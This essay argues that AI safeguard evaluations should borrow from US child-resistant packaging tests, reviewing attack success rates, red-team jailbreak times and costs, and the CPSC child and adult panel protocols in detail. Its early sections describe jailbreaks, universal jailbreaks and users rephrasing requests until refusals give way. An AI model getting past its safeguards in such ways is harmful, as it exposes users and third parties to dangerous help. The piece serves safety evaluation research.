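# Testing AI safeguards with ordinary users: what child-resistant packaging tests can teach

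## Why it matters who tries to get past a safeguard

AI safeguards are the measures that stop an AI system from giving people harmful help. Without them, a chatbot that can explain chemistry, write software and discuss medicines could also help a person poison someone or break into a computer. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, filter what users type and what the model writes back, check who holds an account, and monitor use for signs of abuse. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an expert review with advisers from 30 countries, calls this layering defence-in-depth, meaning that when one layer fails, another may still hold.

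A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Most jailbreaks work only on some requests, but a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons, so a person who has one does not have to find a new jailbreak for each question.

Most people who test AI safeguards are experts, unlike most people who use AI. OpenAI alone counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). Child-resistant packaging, such as the push-and-turn cap on a pill bottle, is instead tested by a group of young children, who try to open it, and a group of adults, who try to use it. The share who succeed in each group determines whether the package passes. Whether a similar test would be useful for AI depends partly on what the existing tests measure.

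### How testers check safeguards now

The simplest test is a fixed set of harmful prompts. Someone writes the list once, and a program sends every item to each new model and records the replies. Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* contains 100 blunt requests about self-harm, violence and illegal activity, with results for 81 models. A classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) marks each reply safe or unsafe. Stanford lists the test as saturated, which generally means that leading models score too well for the results to distinguish them. A fixed list also doesn't test what happens when a person rephrases a question after a refusal.

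Automated search supplies some persistence by generating many versions of a request, sending them, and using the replies to choose what to send next. Testers usually report the result as an attack success rate, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define as the fraction of attacks that a human or automated judge counts as successful. They show that the rate depends heavily on how many tries make up one "attack". If a single try works with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. For a request that succeeds 1% of the time, 392 tries (the number in one experiment they examined) give $1-0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. They also reran part of a published comparison on Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. With 50 tries per request and no jailbreak, they got at least one success on 83% of the requests.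 The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original comparison had reached 88%, but with a different judge, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

The version of a product matters too. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) covered six of the seven kinds of harm named in a Canadian bill, in English and French. The share of harmful responses ranged from under 2% on the most resistant system offered to developers to roughly two-thirds on the most permissive consumer product. Ordinary users mostly use consumer products. None of these rates measures injury to anyone. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a small study of three open models, warns against reading a low score as a guarantee of safety or a high one as evidence that harm has occurred.

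The third method is the red team, a group of skilled people who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for any systematic attempt, including automated attacks, to make a model violate its developer's goals or policies. The best-known red team in the narrower sense is probably the one at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), that team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

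The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports vulnerabilities in every system the institute tested and a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, gave jailbreak times of ten minutes and seven hours for what appear to be the same two models.

Other testers have tried to quantify red-team results. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, estimated the dollar cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that this cost varied more than a hundredfold between models, and that for two of them the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a curve for each red-team member, plotting time spent against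 the number of harmful requests they got the system to fulfil. The developer then adjusts the curves for measures such as account bans.

The hours and dollars a capable attacker has to spend don't show what share of a few hundred members of the public would get past a safeguard if they tried. Red-team exercises also tend to end as soon as harmful content appears, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out, so they don't show whether a user could do anything with it.

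### Whether anyone can get through, and how many people do

Some tests check whether a skilled person can find any way past a safeguard. A single success shows that a way exists, which is why Chouldechova and colleagues describe some red teaming as a kind of "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism of attack success rates. Other tests measure what share of a given group gets past the safeguard. For these, testers need to define the group, fix the amount of time allowed, and count the people who succeed.

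Safeguard tests should count how many people get past the safeguard. Suppose 100 participants make ten attempts each, and 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The attack success rate is 2%. The failure rate per user is the share of participants who got past the safeguard at least once in the session. If 20 different people succeeded once each, that rate is 20%. If two people succeeded every time and nobody else did, it is 2%. The first system lets through ten times as many people, even though the attack success rate is the same.

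The answers can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Two hundred adults with no special skill spend an hour with chatbot A, and another 200 with chatbot B. Each person has a list of requests the chatbot should refuse, most of which involve everyday harms such as dangerous dieting advice or help with harassing a neighbour.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Red team | Finds a universal jailbreak for biological weapons in 40 minutes | Finds none in three weeks |
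| Adults who get something they should not | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |

Chatbot A refuses consistently, but it can be bypassed with a technique that none of the 200 ordinary users would have thought of. Chatbot B's developer put nearly all its effort into blocking requests about weapons, and many people get past its weak refusals on other topics by asking again. A report based only on the red team's results would rank B far ahead of A.

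Chatbot B's pattern is possible only because the experts and the public wanted different things. On any single request, an expert can do whatever a member of the public does, so a system that gives way to a quarter of the public on that request will not hold against experts. But a system can give way to experts and still hold against the public, as chatbot A did. Real systems seem to be this uneven across subjects. Davies reported that getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, while getting other harmful content took ten minutes.

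If one in a thousand of 1.2 billion weekly users tries to get past a safeguard in a given week, that is 1.2 million people. At chatbot B's 25% success rate, 300,000 of them would succeed, compared with 6,000 at chatbot A's 0.5% rate. These figures only illustrate scale, because the one in a thousand is made up and people told to try by a tester will not behave quite like people at home. Chatbot A's number could also jump if the expert published the jailbreak, and for some harms a single success is too many, so expert attackers are still necessary in those cases.

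### Three kinds of ordinary user

An ordinary user is anyone who lacks an expert attacker's skill at defeating safeguards. A novice, by contrast, lacks training in the hazardous subject, as a non-biologist asking about pathogens does, but may still be very good at prompting. Ordinary users have quite different aims, and a test has to allow for that.

Some people try to get past a safeguard because they are curious about what the system will do, and a refusal makes them more curious. For example, a 12-year-old might ask a chatbot how to make a firework, get a refusal, and spend the next half hour rewording the question. The child may not intend any harm. Of all AI users, the curious ones are most like a toddler with a pill bottle. They are also the easiest to study, because a test session asks people to try things out.

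Other users are careless or unaware. They receive harmful output without looking for it, and may pass it on to somebody else. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues had evaluators rate the advice that three chatbots gave on money and health. Evaluators who knew nothing about the user rated the answers 5 on a 7-point scale ("safe"), while those who knew that the user was highly vulnerable rated identical answers 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For example, a person deep in debt might ask a general question about investing and get an answer that would suit somebody with savings. Adding details about the user to the prompt did not fully close the gap, whether they were details that users said they would disclose or details that professionals thought relevant to safety. Nobody in this study was trying to get past a safeguard, so a test that counts only jailbreaks would score all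 of these conversations as successes for the safeguard.

Some people who try to get past a safeguard mean harm but have no particular skill. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, a review of 100 empirical studies of young people and AI (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026), cites the case of a 17-year-old whom Spanish police investigated in 2025 on suspicion of using AI to make and sell fake nude images of 16 female classmates. Someone in this position has a definite goal, probably an hour or two of patience, and whatever tricks circulate among friends. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to get past may well stop such a person, and so may one that takes an expert ten minutes. We can't judge this from the expert's time alone, because nobody has measured how it relates to whether an unskilled person gives up.

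### The rule for medicine bottles

US law has dealt with a similar problem since the Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970. The U.S. Code defines "special packaging", the legal term for child-resistant packaging, as packaging that is "significantly difficult for children under five years of age to open", or to get a harmful amount out of, within a reasonable time. It must also be "not difficult for normal adults to use properly", but it need not keep out every child. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Poison Prevention Packaging* still had this wording in June 2026, and federal rules turn it into fixed age bands and pass marks. Chen, Bello and colleagues (2018), in *Chasing red herrings*, describe the resulting test as meant to mimic a child finding the package at home.

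The Act covers household substances, not software, so applying it to AI is an analogy. Under an equivalent definition for AI, a named group of people would have to find it significantly difficult to get harmful help in a reasonable time, and people with legitimate work would have to find the system easy to use. The definition would also allow in advance for some people getting through. This allowance is the least familiar part in AI safety, where testers tend to report that every system can be broken and leave readers to decide how much that matters.

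No published AI evaluation appears to have adopted a protocol of this kind, with panels of participants recruited to fixed rules and a failure rate, set beforehand, that decides whether the product passes. The likeliest place for an exception is ARIA, a programme of the US standards agency NIST that includes field tests with people. The comparison with children's products has certainly reached policy debate, as in Tech Policy Press' *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?*

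A few studies come close to such a test. Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, used software to prepare prompts in seven risk areas. Trained testers then replayed and refined the prompts in ChatGPT on an account set up for a child, and checked the linked parent's inbox for alerts. They tested the real product, but no child took part. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a watchdog group, had researchers pose as vulnerable teenagers and then repeated their questions on a large scale. It classed more than half of ChatGPT's 1,200 responses as dangerous, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. That figure is a share of responses, not of teenagers, and an adult who knows what a test is looking for may ask more pointed questions than a teenager would, or miss questions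 a teenager would ask.

*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) is closer in one respect, because it recruited people of differing skill and compared them. Participants in its expert groups tended to score higher, and some in its novice groups (people with less prior knowledge) failed at every attempt. The chatbots of 2024 are long out of date and the study set no pass mark, but its results suggest that how strong a safeguard looks depends on who tries to get past it.

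## How a child-resistant package is tested

The US test for child-resistant packaging specifies who takes part, how long they have, and most of what the tester may say to them. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Testing procedure for special packaging* sets out the steps, and the section before it, *Poison prevention packaging standards* (2015), sets the pass marks. The steps and pass marks were the same in June 2026 as in the 2015 edition. They go back to a 1995 revision by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency in charge of the rules. The CPSC explained many of the rules in *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995).

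The protocol has two halves, and a package must pass both. The child test measures resistance by counting how many people get something they should not. The adult test measures ease of use by counting how many legitimate users can do what they came to do. Anyone who follows the protocol may run the tests. CPSC does not approve packages before they go on sale. Instead, the company that fills the package with the product must certify that it passes.

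### Preparing the packages

A testing agency that assembles its own bottles leaves them closed for at least 72 hours so the liner inside the cap settles into shape. Before the child test, an adult opens and recloses each bottle where the children can't see. Some companies wanted testers to tighten every cap to a set force instead. CPSC refused, because a machine closes a bottle only once, at the factory, and a child at home will usually find a bottle that a person has closed.

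The tester also removes any outer box or tamper seal that is not part of the child-resistant design. Otherwise a child might spend five minutes trying to open a cardboard box, and the cap would seem more child-resistant than it is. Adults receive the outer box if the opening instructions are on it, but the time they spend taking the package out does not count.

A package must keep working for the number of openings normal for its size and contents, and while in contact with the product inside. To check for wear, testers can open and close each package ten times, or another set number, before giving it to the children. In *Poison Prevention Packaging Act Testing Issues*, a CPSC staff presentation, Smith and Barone (2005) advise giving children the packages in their easiest-to-open condition and adults the packages in their hardest-to-open condition, so that each half of the test covers the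 worst case.

### Choosing the children

Each panel has 50 children aged 42 to 51 months, or about three and a half to four and a quarter years. Fifteen are 42 to 44 months old, 20 are 45 to 48 months old, and 15 are 49 to 51 months old. The numbers of boys and girls in each age group may differ by no more than 10% of the group's size, so a group of 15 has to split eight to seven.

The age bands are narrow because children even a few months older are more likely to open a package. Dixon (2019), in *Insights into Little Hands, Teeth and Old Ladies*, analysed her testing firm's records on 16,088 children. In tests of packages that passed, 5.9% of children aged 42 to 43 months opened the package, compared with 10.7% of those aged 50 to 51 months. A tester who could fill a panel with the youngest children would therefore see fewer openings.

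Packaging companies objected that the panel was too old, since two-year-olds were involved in almost half of poisoning incidents. CPSC replied that the law protects every child under five, and that a test on two-year-olds would leave older children unprotected. It added that the panel leaves out children aged 52 to 59 months, the most capable of those at risk. The children on the panel are therefore more capable than the typical poisoning victim, but less capable than the oldest children the law covers.

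No more than 20% of the children in a panel may come from one site, so a panel needs at least five nurseries or similar places. No tester may test more than 30% of the children, so it also needs at least four testers. CPSC introduced these limits to make results more consistent. Without them, one unusual nursery or one very encouraging tester could decide the outcome.

Children with an illness, injury or disability that would interfere with the test do not take part. A parent or guardian signs a consent form, although CPSC will not reject another tester's results just for lack of one. Each child tests at most two packages, which must have different types of closure, presumably so that what a child learns on the first does not help with the second.

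### The ten-minute session

The tester takes two children to a quiet, well-lit spot in a place they know, usually their own nursery school. Companies asked to use central test locations, which would have been easier to organise. CPSC refused because a child in a strange place, away from a parent and paired with a stranger, might be too distracted to try properly.

The tester chats with the children to put them at ease, but must not tell them the test is a game or fun, let them think it is a race, or offer a reward. The regulations don't give a reason, but doing any of these would probably change how hard the children try, and the effect would probably vary between testers.

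The tester then hands each child an identical package and says, "Please try to open this for me." The children have five minutes. They can stand up, get down on the floor, and bang the package or pry at it. They can talk about how to open it and watch each other, but they can't try the other child's package. If a child gets bored or frustrated, the tester gently encourages them to keep trying. A child who still refuses holds the package in their lap until the other child finishes, and the pair stays in the results unless the refusing child disrupts the other. If a child puts anyone in danger, the tester stops the test and drops the pair.

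Testing children in pairs seems to make it harder for a package to pass, because they can copy each other. In The Dieline's *The Long Road to Certification; Designing & Testing Child-Resistant Packaging For Cannabis*, a designer who watched such sessions recalls that once one child opened a box, the second was much more likely to open it too. This is one person's impression, but it is consistent with the rule that lets the children watch and talk to each other.

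When a child opens a package, the tester thanks the child, puts the package out of reach, and doesn't ask the child to open it again. That child counts as one test failure. Smith and Barone note that the method makes no difference, so chewing through a cap counts the same as opening it properly. A child who tries 40 different things and succeeds on the last also counts once, so the result is a failure rate per user.

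If either child still has a closed package after five minutes, the tester gives a demonstration. The children put their packages aside, and the tester holds up a separate one about two feet away and opens it at normal speed, without exaggerated movements or any explanation. According to Dixon, the demonstration is silent because it copies what a child might see at home. Parents often open medicine bottles in front of their children but rarely explain how.

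Unless both children have already used their teeth, the tester next says, "You can use your teeth if you want to." CPSC explains that children often use their teeth on packages at home but are less likely to in front of an adult they don't know. Depending on age, between 5% and 7% of children in Dixon's records used their teeth before the demonstration, and between 39% and 48% did afterwards. Using teeth can matter a great deal for some closures. With snap caps, 17% of the children who used their teeth in the first five minutes opened the package, compared with 7% of those who did not.

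Some companies complained that children who had just heard this sentence put the package straight into their mouths instead of copying the demonstration. They wanted the tester to mention teeth before the demonstration. CPSC answered that the demonstration might then make the children forget about their teeth. It was also unwilling to make the test harder or easier without evidence that the test needed changing.

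The children then have five more minutes. At the end, the tester thanks them and warns them never to open such packages when they are alone. If they were allowed to use their teeth, the tester also tells them not to put things like this in their mouths again.

### How many openings a package can have

A package passes if at least 85% of children fail to open it in the first five minutes and at least 80% fail to open it in the full ten. In a test with 200 children, up to 30 can open it before the demonstration and up to 40 in total. It makes sense for the second threshold to be lower, since by then the children have had twice as long and have seen how the package works.

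Until 1995, every test used 200 children. CPSC then switched to a sequential test, which starts with 50 children and adds 50 at a time, up to 200, if the result is still unclear. All the numbers in the table are running totals, and the ten-minute columns include the openings from the first five minutes.

| Children tested so far | First 5 min: pass | First 5 min: continue | First 5 min: fail | Full 10 min: pass | Full 10 min: continue | Full 10 min: fail |
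|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0–3 | 4–10 | 11 or more | 0–5 | 6–14 | 15 or more |
| 100 | 4–10 | 11–18 | 19 or more | 6–15 | 16–24 | 25 or more |
| 150 | 11–18 | 19–25 | 26 or more | 16–25 | 26–34 | 35 or more |
| 200 | 19–30 | none | 31 or more | 26–40 | none | 41 or more |

A package has to meet both marks, so a "continue" result in either half of the table means testing another 50 children. The pass ranges in the lower rows start above zero because a package with fewer openings would already have passed.

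The early cut-offs are further apart than the final ones. After 50 children, a package passes if at most five (10%) have opened it within ten minutes and fails if at least 15 (30%) have. A small panel can look unusually good or bad by luck, so the table allows an early decision only when the result is well away from the 20% limit. After 200 children there is no middle range, and the package passes with 40 or fewer openings and fails with 41 or more.

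Smith and Barone call a result in the middle range "perfectly acceptable" as long as the package passes by the time 200 children have tried it.

### Packs with separate doses

Unlike a bottle, a blister pack holds each tablet in its own pocket, so a child may get into only some of them. In tests of this kind of package, called unit packaging in the regulations, a child counts as a failure after getting into more than eight units, or into the number that could cause serious injury or illness in a 25-pound (11.4 kg) child, whichever is lower.

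For example, if three tablets of a medicine could seriously harm a child of that weight, a child who gets at three counts as a failure. If serious harm would take 20 tablets, a child counts as a failure on getting at the ninth. These packs have only one pass mark, which requires at least 80% of children to stay below the limit for the full ten minutes.

The first part of the rule ties the test to the harm the package is meant to prevent. The second part allows for uncertainty about how much of a product is dangerous. Regulators originally set the limit at five units, then raised it to eight in 1973 after finding five too restrictive. During the 1995 revision, some companies asked CPSC to drop the eight-unit limit but could not offer another way to decide what larger amount would be harmful.

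Other companies argued that blister packs are child-resistant by nature, because a child has to open the pockets one at a time. But CPSC's data on ordinary unit packs showed that 80% to 90% of children could get into at least one. A poison-control representative had also described cases in which a single tablet of certain medicines left a child in a coma and with brain damage, so slowing the child down is not enough for those medicines.

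Testers count every unit from which a child removed, or could have removed, some of the product. If a child bites a small hole over a hard tablet, the tablet may still be out of reach, but the same hole over a tablet that crumbles easily counts as access because the child could suck out the powder.

### Testing with adults

The adult panel has 100 people: 25 aged 50 to 54, 25 aged 55 to 59, and 50 aged 60 to 70. CPSC chose older adults because people who struggle with child-resistant caps often leave them off, which removes the protection. Seventy per cent are women, mainly because women have less strength on average than men of the same age, and partly because they did most of the child care. The panel is therefore weighted towards the adults who will have the most trouble opening the package. The child panel is similarly weighted towards the children most able to open it.

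At most 24% of the adults may come from one site and at most 35% may have the same tester, so a test needs at least five sites and three testers. CPSC also wanted to keep out practised participants, so nobody may take more than two tests in one sitting, and the second must use a different type of package. CPSC recommends against going back to the same group more than three or four times a year, because people who failed may not volunteer again, which would gradually leave a group that is good at opening packages.

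Each adult works alone and gets only the instructions that will be printed on the package or come with it when sold. Companies with new designs asked that testers tell participants to follow the directions very carefully. CPSC refused because nobody gets that reminder at home, but it agreed to add a line to its consent form saying that the packages may be unfamiliar. The form also states that CPSC is testing the package, not the participants.

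In the first trial, the adult has up to five minutes to read the instructions, open the package and close it again. The adult then has one minute to open and close an identical package. To count as a success, a person has to open the first package and both open and properly close the second within these limits. The first trial gives people time to learn how an unfamiliar cap works. The second checks that they can then use the package reasonably quickly, since CPSC thought hardly anyone would spend five minutes on a bottle at home. The tester does not mention the time limits, because CPSC thought mentioning them could make people anxious.

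The package passes if at least 90 of the 100 adults succeed. Unlike the child test, this one has only one panel. CPSC had proposed adding more adults, up to 400, when a result was close, but dropped the idea after companies objected to the extra testing. A package that about 90% of older adults can use may therefore pass one test and fail the next. CPSC accepted this because its main aim was to get rid of the hardest packages, which fall well short of 90%.

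### Deciding which adults count

Some people can't open any bottle with a cap, and testers would learn little about the child-resistant design from their results. An adult who fails to open the test package in the first five minutes therefore gets two ordinary packages, one with a snap cap and one with a screw cap, and has one minute to open and close each. The tester replaces adults who can't manage both and keeps the rest in the panel as failures.

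CPSC first proposed giving this screening test to everyone before the main test. Testing firms reported that the number of packages frustrated and confused people, so now only people who fail the main test take it. One company suggested excluding any older person who could not open the child-resistant package itself, but CPSC pointed out that every package would then score 100%.

Another suggestion was to exclude people who give up within two minutes. CPSC rejected it because people who give up in a test probably give up at home too, and may be the most likely to leave the cap off or move the tablets to another container.

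Closing the package is harder to judge than opening it, because a push-and-turn cap can look closed when it is still loose. When the tester can't tell by looking or with an instrument, CPSC has children try to open the packages that the adults seem to have closed, using the usual ten-minute test. The children may open up to 20% of these packages without penalty, as in the ordinary child test, and each opening beyond that counts as an adult failure.

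Dixon's records suggest this check is worth having. Children opened 8.6% to 13.3% of the push-and-turn packages that women in their fifties had closed, and 11.7% to 16.3% of those that women aged 60 to 70 had closed, depending on the children's age.

Products that must come in aerosol or metal containers follow an easier rule. A panel of 100 adults aged 18 to 45 gets a single five-minute trial, and 90% must succeed.

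### How the international standard differs

Many other countries use *Child-resistant packaging* (2015), also known as ISO 8317, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO confirmed in 2021 that this edition was current. It uses the same age ranges for children and adults as the US test, and the same marks of 85%, 80% and 90%. ISO's *Child-resistant packaging* (1989) had used adults aged 18 to 65, but the adult age ranges now match because ISO's *Child-resistant packaging* (2003) adopted CPSC's panel of older adults.

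The main difference is that an ISO tester can stop the child test without waiting for a full group of 50. The tester plots the packages opened against those not opened, and stops when the plot crosses a limit line. *Protecting the consumer with child resistant packaging standards*, from BSI, Britain's national standards body, reports that the test usually needs only 30 to 60 children but can need 200.

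ISO is looser about who runs the test. The 2015 edition dropped its limits on how many children or adults one tester could handle and how many adults could come from one site. According to Dixon, it also leaves out the sentence about teeth, which probably makes it easier for a package to pass. ISO 8317 covers only reclosable packages, and separate European standards cover blister packs and other non-reclosable packages.

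CPSC does not accept the ISO test in place of its own, because of "key differences in the test methods". It made an exception during the COVID-19 pandemic, from June 2020 to June 2022.

### An invented bottle

Suppose a company wants to sell iron tablets in a new bottle with a push-and-turn cap. The bottle and the results here are invented, but the rules are the US ones.

The company hires a testing firm, which recruits 50 children at five nurseries and divides them among four testers. In the first five minutes, three children open the bottle. After the demonstration, five more open it, for a total of eight. Three is a pass for the first five minutes, but eight is in the "continue" range for the full ten, so the firm recruits another 50 children, and then 50 more.

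| Children tested so far | Opened in first 5 minutes | Opened in full 10 minutes | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 (pass) | 8 (continue) | Firm tests 50 more |
| 100 | 7 (pass) | 17 (continue) | Firm tests 50 more |
| 150 | 12 (pass) | 24 (pass) | Bottle passes the child test |

After five minutes, 92% of the children have not opened the bottle, and after ten minutes 84% still have not.

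The firm then tests adults. Seven of the first 100 can't open the bottle in five minutes, so they try the two ordinary packages. Four can't manage those either, and the firm replaces them with four new people, who all open the bottle. The other three stay in the panel as failures. Of the 97 adults who opened the first bottle, two can't open and close the second within a minute. That leaves 95 apparent successes, well above the pass mark.

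The testers can't tell by looking whether the 95 caps are properly closed, so they give those bottles to children, who open 26 of them. The test allows for 20% of the 95 being opened, which is 19, and counts the other seven as adult failures. Adding the five earlier failures makes 12, so the bottle scores 88%.

The bottle fails because too many older adults left the cap loose, even though most children couldn't open it when a tester had closed it. The company will have to make the cap easier to close. It should then repeat the child test as well, because the new cap might also be easier for children to open.

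## What packaging tests achieved and what they missed

Child-resistant packaging has probably saved the lives of several hundred children in the United States. Most of the evidence comes from CPSC, which also writes the rules. One economist concluded that safety caps did more harm than good. For more than 20 years, the test passed caps that many older people couldn't open, and some people left them off.

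### Deaths and poisonings after the rules

Gregory Rodgers, a researcher in CPSC's economics directorate, made the best-known estimate by studying deaths from prescription drugs, which have needed child-resistant packaging since 1974. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver* (1996), he credited the packaging with a 45% fall in annual deaths of young children from these drugs, and with saving about 460 lives in all.

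*Paediatric poisoning fatalities* (Dervišević, Ajanović and colleagues, 2026) still puts the fall in fatal medicine poisonings among under-fives at nearly 45%. It names no study for this figure, and the nearest citation is to research on how children behave after watching someone open a container. The figure almost certainly comes from Rodgers. If so, the review applies it too broadly, because his estimate covered prescription drugs and not over-the-counter medicines. His estimate is also 30 years old and can't show how well today's packages work.

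CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* had earlier estimated that the rules for aspirin and oral prescription medicines together saved about 700 children since the early 1970s. This figure overlaps with Rodgers's 460, so the two can't be added. CPSC's staff adjusted for changes in how much medicine people took and for the general decline in accidental deaths among children. Without the second adjustment, the estimate would have included children who survived because accidental deaths were falling anyway.

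Another way to separate the effect of packaging from general progress is to look at products that the rules did not cover. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported CPSC's estimates of emergency-room visits by children under five who had swallowed something harmful:

| | 1974 | 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered by the rules | 48,000 (2.9 per 1,000 children) | 34,000 (2.0 per 1,000) |
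| Products not covered | 51,000 (3.2 per 1,000) | 56,000 (3.3 per 1,000) |

The rate fell by almost a third for covered products and rose slightly for the others. If parents had become more careful, both rates would probably have fallen, so this is fairly good evidence that the packaging itself helped.

Aspirin was one of the first products required to have a safety cap. *Effect of Safety Packaging on Aspirin Ingestion by Children* estimates that, two to three years after the rule, poisonings were 45% to 55% lower than before it for baby aspirin and 40% to 45% lower for other aspirin products.

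### Whether safety caps made parents less careful

The economist W. Kip Viscusi also studied aspirin and reached the opposite conclusion. In a 1984 article he argued that parents who trusted safety caps took less care over where they kept the bottle and became less careful with other products, which he called a "lulling effect". Some parents also left the bottles uncapped because the caps were hard to open.

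The Wichita Liberty blog post *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous* reprints Viscusi's main figures. Viscusi found no change in the trend of aspirin poisonings after the caps arrived in 1972, but poisonings from analgesics (painkillers) rose from 1.1 per 1,000 children under five in 1971 to 1.5 per 1,000 in 1980. Growing sales explained part of the rise, but 47% of it came from an upward shift that began in 1972 and that sales did not explain. Viscusi estimated that this shift amounted to 3,500 extra poisonings a year, and thought the most likely cause was that the caps had lulled parents into taking less care. The blog post wrongly describes these poisonings as deaths.

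Viscusi took the argument further the next year in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*. He found no clear evidence, in either national data or injury data on particular products, that the CPSC's actions had made products safer.

The two aspirin results conflict partly because they measure different things. One compares the number of poisonings before and after the rule. Viscusi asked whether poisonings fell faster after the rule than they had been falling already. If they were already falling steeply, both results could be right, and the caps would explain little of the drop. But the existing decline would have had to be very steep, about a fifth every year, for poisonings to halve in three years without the caps.

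The painkiller result is weaker than it looks because it rests on a rise that Viscusi could not otherwise explain. Careless parents could have caused it, but so could anything else that changed around 1972, such as how often people called a poison centre. The emergency-room figures also suggest that any spillover was small. Between 1974 and 1981, the rate for products outside the rules rose by 0.1 per 1,000 children, while the rate for covered products fell by 0.9. However, these figures are not conclusive because they begin two years after the shift that Viscusi found.

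CPSC itself responded poorly to the objection that people who switched to safety caps might become less careful. When somebody raised it during the 1995 revision of the test, CPSC called it speculative and said it was not aware of any evidence that this had happened when the caps were first introduced. Viscusi had published that kind of evidence 11 years earlier. CPSC could have disputed his analysis, but its response doesn't mention him.

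The evidence of lulling is better for cigarette lighters, which US rules have required to be child-resistant since 1994. In one test, only 5% of children could work a child-resistant lighter, 87% below the share who could work an ordinary one. Viscusi and a colleague, Cavallo, also surveyed parents. More than 80% agreed that the new lighters would give them greater peace of mind and make it less necessary to talk to their children about lighter safety, and 48% thought that parents would be less careful about where they left the lighters.

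These are opinions, not records of what parents did, but they make it hard to dismiss lulling altogether. Still, the effect would have to be very large to cancel the benefit. If 87% fewer children can work a lighter, children would need to get hold of lighters nearly eight times as often for the same number to light one.

### Why CPSC changed the adult test

Viscusi and CPSC did agree that people leave difficult caps off. In a survey of about 3,000 consumers that CPSC cited in 1995, 313 had left a child-resistant cap off, 389 had moved the contents to another container, and 232 had replaced the cap with an ordinary one. In the first group, 42% did so because the cap was difficult to use, as did 43% of the second group and 59% of the third.

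All of these caps could have come from packages that passed the adult test. Until the revision, all packages were subject to the easier adult test now used only for aerosol and metal containers. It measured whether adults aged 18 to 45 could manage a cap within five minutes, not whether they found it easy. When CPSC asked 800 people in the same age range about typical packages that had passed, 22% to 64% found them difficult, depending on the type of package.

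Older people had much more trouble. With some packages that met the old standard, up to 44% of people aged 61 to 75 could not open them. CPSC went back to tests from the 1980s and compared how different age groups had done with the same packages. These are the shares of adults who succeeded with the two hardest:

| | Aged 18–45 | Aged 51–70 | Aged 61–75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First package | 95.3% | 79.8% | 76.3% |
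| Second package | 92.5% | 76.8% | 76.0% |

Both packages pass with the younger adults, though not always by much, and both fail by more than ten percentage points with either older group. The pass mark is 90% for every group, so whether these packages pass depends only on which age group tests them.

CPSC staff preferred to count how many older adults could use the package, rather than keep the younger panel and ask people whether the package was difficult. They thought opinions would be harder to verify and would vary more from test to test. They also reasoned that a cap most 65-year-olds can manage will seem easy to a 30-year-old.

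CPSC first raised the idea of the change in 1983, proposed a rule in 1990 and issued it in 1995. Companies, many of which had objected, did not have to comply until January 1998.

Some argued that older people were not the "normal adults" the law referred to. CPSC answered that Congress had meant the broad range of adults without a handicap that stops them from using the packaging, and that the physical abilities of older and younger adults overlap a good deal. The proposed test panel was aged 60 to 75, but CPSC compromised on ages 50 to 70 because the data showed that this younger panel would also weed out the hardest packages. The main industry coalition then endorsed the rule.

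A more serious objection was that a cap that is easier for adults to open would also be easier for children. When CPSC tested newer reclosable packages on both groups, 95% to 99% of adults aged 60 to 75 could use them, and 97% to 100% of the children failed to open them. One company submitted graphs that seemed to show a trade-off, but it did not identify the packages or supply the raw data, and two of the five packages in the graphs still scored at least 96% in both tests. A good design can therefore do well in both tests, although this doesn't mean that every existing cap could be made easier to open without any trade-off.

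Companies also calculated that each percentage point of child resistance lost would mean 32 million more packages that a child could open, since they produced about 3.2 billion child-resistant packages a year. CPSC replied that a package with its cap off or loose is less than 9% child-resistant, compared with at least 80% for a properly closed one that has passed the test.

A short calculation shows why this reply is convincing. Let $s$ be the share of packages that adults close properly, $r$ the share of children whom a closed package keeps out, and $m$ the share whom a badly closed one keeps out. The share of children kept out overall is

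$$P = s\,r + (1-s)\,m.$$

Suppose a difficult cap keeps out 95% of children, but adults close only 80% of the packages properly. If $m$ is 9%, $P$ is $0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.09$, or about 78%. An easier cap keeps out only 90% of children, but if adults close 90% of the packages properly, $P$ rises to about 82%. The easier cap does better if adults close more than about 85% of the packages properly. These closing rates are invented, but the same calculation applies to any safeguard that people can avoid, including an AI filter so strict that users move to another product.

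Other companies wanted CPSC to rely on competition or public education. CPSC pointed out that easier caps had barely reached the market in more than 20 years, partly because customers dealt with the old ones by leaving them off. Education can't help a person who is physically unable to open the bottle. The need for easier packaging was especially clear for household chemicals. In one commenter's data, 10 of 12 packages scored below 90% with older adults, and two scored below 50%.

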